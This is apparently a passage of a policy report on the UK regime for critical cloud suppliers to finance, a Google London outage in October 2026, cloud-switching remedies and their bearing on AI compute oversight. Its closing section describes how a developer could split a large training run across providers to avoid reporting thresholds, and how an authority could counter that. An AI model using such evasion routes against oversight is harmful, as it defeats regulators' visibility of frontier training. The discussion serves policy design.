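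Anthropic's share prospectus already contains part of this information, but it is written for people who want to know what the contracts will cost. It doesn't have to include the name of the supplier that runs the login system, even though that supplier can matter more to users than one with a contract worth billions. A common format would also let a supervisor compare developers, which is nearly impossible when each company chooses what to disclose.

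If the register covered only outside contracts, Google DeepMind might appear to have hardly any suppliers, even though a fault in Google's own data centres could disable its models. The rules should therefore count a developer's own sites and internal services as dependencies. DORA is a partial precedent, since financial firms also record technology services they buy from companies in their own group.

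Developers could reasonably object that the registers would expose commercial secrets to their rivals. A supervisor could keep each register confidential and publish only the overlaps, such as how many developers depend on a given provider. It would also have to protect the registers from attackers.

A supplier register could make reports on large training runs, like those the US government planned in 2024, more complete. An authority with the register would know which providers to ask about a developer's total computing power, and would notice if one of them failed to report. The register could not replace such reports because it would not record chip-hours.

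## The UK's critical third parties regime and the London outage of October 2026

The United Kingdom has its own regime for supervising the technology companies its financial system depends on, which it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designated the first four, which belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with effect from July 13, 2026. Ninety-nine days later, a Google data centre serving the London region lost power, and customers of several banks reported problems. The outage was an early test of the regime. It also strengthened the case for a different remedy, making it easier for customers to change providers or use several.

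### From a worry to a law

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. It began monitoring banks' reliance on outside suppliers in 2017 and on cloud providers in 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2021 the committee concluded that this reliance could increase the risk to financial stability unless regulators oversaw the providers directly.

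At the time, the regulators could only set rules for banks and other financial firms, which then had to negotiate suitable contracts with their suppliers. HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022) explains why the government thought this was not enough. More than 65% of UK firms used the same four providers for cloud infrastructure in 2020. A bank can prepare for trouble at its own supplier, but it cannot control how many other banks use that supplier. It may also lack the information or bargaining power to assess how resilient the supplier is.

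Parliament created the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Act lets the Treasury designate a provider and gives three regulators powers over it: the Bank of England; the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank and supervises banks and insurers; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. The regulators consulted on their rules in December 2023 and published the final version in November 2024. The rules took effect on January 1, 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* points out that they bound a provider only after designation. They therefore applied to no provider for more than 18 months.

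### Why designation took so long

Part of the delay was planned. The Treasury intended to start designating providers only after the regulators had finished their rules, and it expected each case to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation. The provider would usually have three months to comment, and the Treasury would take up to three more to decide.

That accounts for only about a third of the time between the rules and the first designations. Rachel Blake, the minister responsible, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Treasury had spent time on written and face-to-face discussions with the companies so that its decisions would be "proportionate and targeted", according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). She did not explain in the letter why the process took so long for four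 companies whose importance was obvious. The EU's rules took effect 16 days after the British ones, and its authorities named 19 providers about eight months before the Treasury named its first four.

The Treasury Committee had warned of the danger in a 2019 report on IT failures at financial firms. After the Amazon outage of October 2025, its chair, Meg Hillier, asked the government why it had not designated Amazon. On November 4, 2025, Blake's predecessor, Lucy Rigby, told the committee that she expected the first designation within a year, according to Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties' under FSMA 2023* (2025). In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the committee urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers. Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) mentions that report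 in its account of the July decision.

The government met Rigby's deadline with nearly four months to spare. But if the Treasury had designated Google at the start of 2025, the regulators would have had almost 22 months to examine its London region before the power failed.

### The test and who applies it

The Treasury may designate a provider only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the provider's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

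The UK test, unlike the EU's, has no numerical thresholds. A provider used only by the 20 largest banks could fail the EU's 10% test for the banking sector, but the Treasury could still designate it because of which banks use it. Without thresholds, however, a company cannot easily predict whether it will be designated, and outsiders cannot check the decision against published figures.

The regulators normally recommend a provider, and the Treasury decides whether to designate it. The Treasury can also designate a provider without a recommendation, but it must always consult the regulators and the provider first. It designates providers through regulations that neither house of Parliament debates or approves. The regulators review the list periodically and can recommend removing a provider.

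The first regulations named Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes these regulations as the start of a rolling programme. Wraight reported that the Treasury had added five more suppliers by mid-November, including Bloomberg and the asset manager BlackRock. The law doesn't limit how many suppliers can be named, though Blake told the committee that the number would stay small.

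### Duties and powers

Designated providers must follow six general rules similar to the principles for financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. They also have more specific duties, including resilience tests, regular self-assessments and reports on major incidents, as Tech Monitor notes. A resilience test usually starts from a scenario, such as a data centre losing all its power at 7 am on a weekday. The provider then works out whether its services to banks would keep running and, if not, how long recovery would take.

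In its self-assessment, a provider reports how well it meets the rules. It cannot report weaknesses it does not know about, and it may understate those it does. The 2022 plan therefore let the regulators appoint a "skilled person", an independent expert who examines part of the provider's services and reports back. British regulators already used such reviews for banks. The plan also let them appoint investigators, interview the provider's representatives, demand documents and enter premises under a warrant.

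Regulators can also direct a provider to do something or stop doing it. This is stronger than the EU's power to recommend a change and publicise a refusal. As a last resort, British regulators can stop a provider from serving financial firms, but this threat is hardly credible against AWS or Microsoft, for the same reason as in the EU. A direction to repair a particular fault by a set date would be much more practical.

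### Services to finance only

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says oversight covers only the resilience of the services a provider supplies to UK financial firms. The Treasury designates the whole company, but tells it which of its services count as material. According to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), the provider's wider operations are outside the regime. The regulators could ask Google about the emergency generators that back up a bank's payment system, but the regime gives them no reason to ask which AI models Google trains in the same building.

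The provider's other customers may also benefit, because a backup generator that works protects everyone in the building. But nobody in the regime represents them. If Google had to choose which systems to restore first after a power failure, the financial regulators could argue for the banks, while a hospital could rely only on its contract with Google.

Banks must still investigate their suppliers, manage the risks and plan for a failure, and they cannot treat designation as proof of quality. The technology adviser Mark Neely observes in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (2026) that the bank remains accountable to its customers for infrastructure it neither controls nor can easily supervise. This is defensible because a bank chooses its provider and decides how much to spend on a back-up, and it would have less reason to pay for one if it were not accountable. But the arrangement is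 fair only if the bank can learn enough about the provider to choose sensibly, which the government doubted in 2022.

### How the London zone lost power

Google's London region, europe-west2, has three availability zones. The failure began in a data centre that hosts one of them, europe-west2-b. Google Cloud (2026) published its final report on November 4.

The data centre had several layers of protection against power loss. Two cables, feeds A and B, brought electricity from the utility company, and either could carry the whole load. Staff could also switch on a standby connection by hand. If the mains failed, batteries would run the machines for about five minutes while diesel generators started. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, was supposed to detect the loss of power and start the generators. A second controller was on standby in case the first broke.

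On October 14, a routine test of the generators revealed problems. To allow repairs, staff opened the circuit breaker on feed B, which disconnected it from the building and left feed A carrying the full load. At 6:53 am on October 20, an underground cable outside the site failed, and feed A lost power.

The generators did not start because the controller's voltage sensors were on the utility's side of the breakers. Feed B was still live up to its open breaker, so the controller registered a healthy supply although no mains power was reaching the machines. It did not check whether the breaker was open. The table shows how the error depended on the state of the two feeds.

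| Situation | Feed A | Feed B, outside the breaker | Breaker B | Mains power inside? | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Live | Live | Closed | Yes | Nothing, correctly |
| Repairs | Live | Live | Open | Yes, through A | Nothing, correctly |
| Both cables fail | Dead | Dead | Open or closed | No | Starts the generators |
| October 20 | Dead | Live | Open | No | Nothing, wrongly |

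By this logic, a test that simulated a complete loss of mains power would have started the generators without revealing the error. The error mattered only when one feed failed while staff had disconnected the other. The second controller did not help because it ran the same logic and used the same sensors.

Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controller blocked that too because it still detected voltage on feed B. They then switched the building to the standby connection, but not before the batteries ran out and the machines lost power at 7 am.

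### Why the disruption lasted six hours

Electricity returned to the data halls at 8:20 am, 80 minutes after the machines went down. Google puts the main disruption at six hours and eight minutes, so the lack of power accounts for only about a fifth of it. Recovering storage took most of the remaining time. The disks had stopped without warning, perhaps while saving data, and the system had to check and repair them. Engineers held back other services that would have made the recovery slower or riskier. They began to return traffic to the zone at 11:45 am, and 99.5% of virtual machines were working by 1:08 pm.

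This was probably the right order. A bank would rather wait until lunchtime for its records than get damaged ones at 9 am. But it means that a plan which assumes service will return as soon as the power does is far too optimistic.

### How the failure reached the other zones

Google tells customers to arrange their own replacements for machines tied to one zone, so those who ran a program only in the failed zone had not paid for protection against its loss. More seriously, some customers in the other two zones also had trouble, including some who had paid for such protection.

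Google gives two main reasons. Some control-plane software in the healthy zones sent requests to components in the failed zone and waited for answers, and the healthy zones also received a sudden surge of work. Suppose three equal zones are each 60% busy. If one fails and the other two share its load, each is 90% busy, which is tight but workable. If all three start at 70%, the remaining two would need 105% of their capacity. In London, some customers could not start replacement machines because the remaining zones lacked capacity.

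Individual products had faults of their own:

- AlloyDB, a database service, took up to 95 minutes to begin switching some customers to a healthy zone, because the notice that should have triggered the switch arrived late.
- Some customers of Cloud SQL, another database service, had paid for automatic switching, but it stalled when the storage underneath did not fail over properly.
- Looker, which businesses use to analyse data, lost about 45% of its installations in the region at first, because it depended on Cloud SQL and on the service that runs its programs.
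- Apigee X, which manages traffic between programs, returned errors for more than seven hours.

The Apigee fault is the simplest. The service keeps three copies of its data and needs a majority of them to work. With one copy in each zone, it can lose a zone and keep running. In some cases, however, a scheduling mistake had put two copies in the zone that lost power. That left only one available, so the service stopped.

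Other systems worked as intended. Bigtable, a database for very large datasets, moved customers with copies in several zones to the healthy ones. Google found no effect outside the London region. Separate zones therefore contained this failure better than they did the Amazon outage of October 2025, but banks that relied on them could still lose service for hours.

### What customers noticed

Revolut, a digital bank, reported problems with card payments and cash withdrawals but said that customers' money and data were safe, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* (2026), a Reuters story. King (2026) writes in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* that customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Bank of Scotland also reported trouble. Neely adds that Revolut's app and cards were still not fully working at 5 pm, almost four hours after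 Google's main disruption ended.

User reports do not prove that Google was the cause in every case. ING Germany also had problems with its website and app that day, but said it had no sign of a connection to an outside provider. Public reports also do not show how each bank had set up its systems. A bank that ran an important service in a single zone made a questionable choice, while one that paid for several zones and still went down has a complaint against Google. The regulators can question both sides, so they are better placed than the public to tell which happened.

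Neely mentions that Monzo, another digital bank, has built a completely separate back-up bank for this kind of emergency. Such a system can leave out some services, because most customers can wait a few hours to apply for a loan if they can still pay by card, withdraw cash and check their balance.

The outage also reached organisations that the regime does not cover. Users reported problems with the National Health Service in England, the parcel company DPD and Royal Mail, although Royal Mail said deliveries were not affected.

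### Which duties applied on October 20

The regulators' rules apply to a provider as soon as the Treasury designates it, so Google already had duties when the power failed, 99 days after its designation. How much the regulators could expect of Google under each duty by then is a separate question.

| Duty or power | Position on October 20, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identify and manage risks to critical services | In force, though the faulty controller was probably older than the designation |
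| Communicate promptly with regulators and affected firms | In force, and directly tested by the outage |
| Report major incidents | In force, and directly tested by the outage |
| Test resilience and assess itself regularly | In force, but Google had had little time to complete a cycle |
| Answer regulators' questions | In force |
| Review by an outside expert | Available to the regulators |

Communication is the easiest duty to judge from public evidence. Google's monitoring alerted its engineers at 7:04 am, but the entry on its public status page dates from 9:35 am, more than two and a half hours after the machines lost power. A two-hour delay matters to a bank that is deciding whether to switch to a back-up or wait. Google may have told the regulators or its largest customers earlier, but in its report it promises faster notices through a system that turns alerts about a location into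 messages for customers, which suggests that it was not satisfied with the delay.

Blaming the new regime for missing the controller's error would be unfair. The regulators could hardly have read the control logic of every generator plant in three months, and Google's own staff had missed the error for longer. But the regulators could ask for a list of every site where maintenance leaves a data centre with only one working feed, and for proof that the generators there start in that condition.

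### How the regulators responded

On the day of the outage, an FCA spokesperson said the authority was talking to Google and the affected firms to understand the impact. The European Banking Authority also asked Google for information about the incident and its possible effects on EU financial institutions, according to *Google Cloud utreds av europeiska myndigheter* (Stenlund, 2026). The cooperation agreement between British and European authorities should help them avoid duplicating work, since both were asking Google about the same building.

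In late November, after the Microsoft outage, the Bank of England said the two failures showed why financial institutions must not depend too heavily on one supplier, the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported. It addressed this warning to the banks. The regulators are known only to have asked Google questions, but much of their work with providers is confidential, and six weeks is a short time for an investigation.

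They can check Google's progress against its own list of repairs. The company corrected the controller and tested the generators under full load by October 26. It planned to check similar controllers at other sites worldwide by November 15, and froze scheduled maintenance at sites with similar layouts. Some dates have already moved. In its first report, on October 27, Google expected the building to return to its normal power supply by October 31, but in the final report it changed this to November 17.

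The data-centre repairs have target dates, but the broader promises of faster notices and more testing of the cloud platform do not. The platform may matter more to the banks, because another data centre will eventually lose power for a different reason, and the zones around it should then keep working. The regulators could issue a direction setting a deadline for proving that they do, for example by cutting off one zone in a planned test and sharing the result with the banks that depend on it.

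### Easier switching as a rival remedy

Supervision is meant to make the few companies that provide most of the cloud more reliable, without reducing their share of the market. The alternative is to give customers more choice, so that fewer depend on the same provider and those who still do can leave if it performs badly.

British politicians made this argument about public services in 2026. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that nearly every UK public body depended on American hyperscalers. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few suppliers, including Microsoft and AWS. After the Microsoft outage in November, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that this dependence also kept British alternatives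 from developing. She added in *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026) that the government could not tell her committee how much it spent on technology or with whom.

After an inquiry into the cloud market, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, reported in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It blamed the low switching rate on technical differences between clouds and on "egress fees", which providers charge customers for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's licence terms put rival cloud providers at a disadvantage when their customers wanted to run Microsoft software.

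The inquiry did not order any changes itself, but it recommended that the CMA use newer powers to investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. If a company has that status, the CMA can set conduct rules for it, for instance on fees or compatibility, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. The recommendation did not include Google, which had a much smaller share of the UK market. Yet it was Google's outage that disrupted British banks in October, which shows that a provider can be critical to finance without dominating the cloud.

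The digital rights group EFF has long argued for interoperability, which means competing products can work together and exchange data. On this view, a company treats its customers better when they can leave without losing much. The argument has some force for the cloud, because Microsoft would have a stronger commercial reason to test its safeguards if its customers could leave in a week instead of months.

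### What switching can and cannot do in an outage

A bank can change cloud provider between 7 am and lunchtime only if it already has a recent copy of its data with the second provider, programs that run there and staff who have practised the switch. Competition rules can make this preparation cheaper, but banks still have to do it.

Rewriting software that relies on one provider's database, and paying for a second set of machines, could easily cost a large bank millions. Egress fees would probably cost less. At an assumed price of five cents a gigabyte, a bank would pay $50,000 to move 1,000 terabytes once, and about $180,000 a year if it then copied ten terabytes of changes to the second provider every day. Common technical standards would therefore do more for resilience than lower fees, though they are harder for a competition authority to impose and could slow the introduction of new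 features.

Spreading banks over more providers can also increase the average time that two banks are unable to pay each other. Suppose 100 banks all use one provider, which fails for six hours a year. During those six hours, no bank can pay another. Now suppose the banks are divided equally among four providers, each of which fails for six hours a year at a different time. Each failure directly affects only 25 banks, which is much better for financial stability. But a payment between two banks needs both of them to work. About three-quarters of pairs would have different providers and be unable to pay each other for 12 hours a year instead of six. The average for all pairs would be about ten and a half hours.

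A supervisor might welcome that exchange because the worst day is much milder, but customers might notice only that payments fail more often. The result is better if banks also keep back-ups with a second provider, because a failure at one provider then doesn't have to stop any bank for long. It is worse if the new providers are less reliable than the hyperscalers, or if all four rent space in the same building.

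### More providers and the oversight of AI training

The argument for overseeing frontier AI through cloud providers depends on there being few of them. If competition policy created many more, an authority tracking large AI training runs would have to collect more reports and check more providers. Smaller providers would also have fewer staff to investigate customers, and some might need the money too badly to refuse a large customer.

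Easier switching also makes it easier to split a training run between providers so that neither has to report it. In the run that Heim and colleagues describe, 60,000 H100s work for 90 days and perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the law made a provider report any run above 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's order, the developer could train with one provider for 45 days, then copy the half-trained model to another and continue there. Each provider would count about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and neither would have to report. Because the halves run one after the other, the developer would avoid the delays that come from splitting a run between distant sites. Copying the model is quick, so the main obstacle is finding a second large cluster at the right time.

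An authority could deal with this by lowering the level at which providers report and adding up the figures itself. If the level were 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the developer would have to use at least nine providers in turn to stay below it at each one. Providers would have to record who ultimately owns each customer, so that the authority could recognise the same customer under different names. The authority would also receive more reports about harmless work. These burdens are administrative, and they would arise even with the present providers, because Anthropic already spreads its work over several of them.

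The two aims may conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different parts of the market. Banks need alternative providers of databases, logins, payments and email, and a medium-sized provider can offer these without owning 60,000 connected AI chips. The CMA's concerns about egress fees and Microsoft's licences also mostly relate to ordinary business computing. The number of companies able to host the largest training runs depends much more on chip prices and access to electricity and credit. A government could therefore encourage competition in ordinary cloud services and still have only a few owners of very large clusters to deal with.

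The British government could question a British company with a large AI cluster more easily than an American one, but the American government would find it harder to do so. If many countries built such clusters to reduce their dependence on American companies, no single government could see most AI training, and oversight would depend on an agreement between governments to share the reports.
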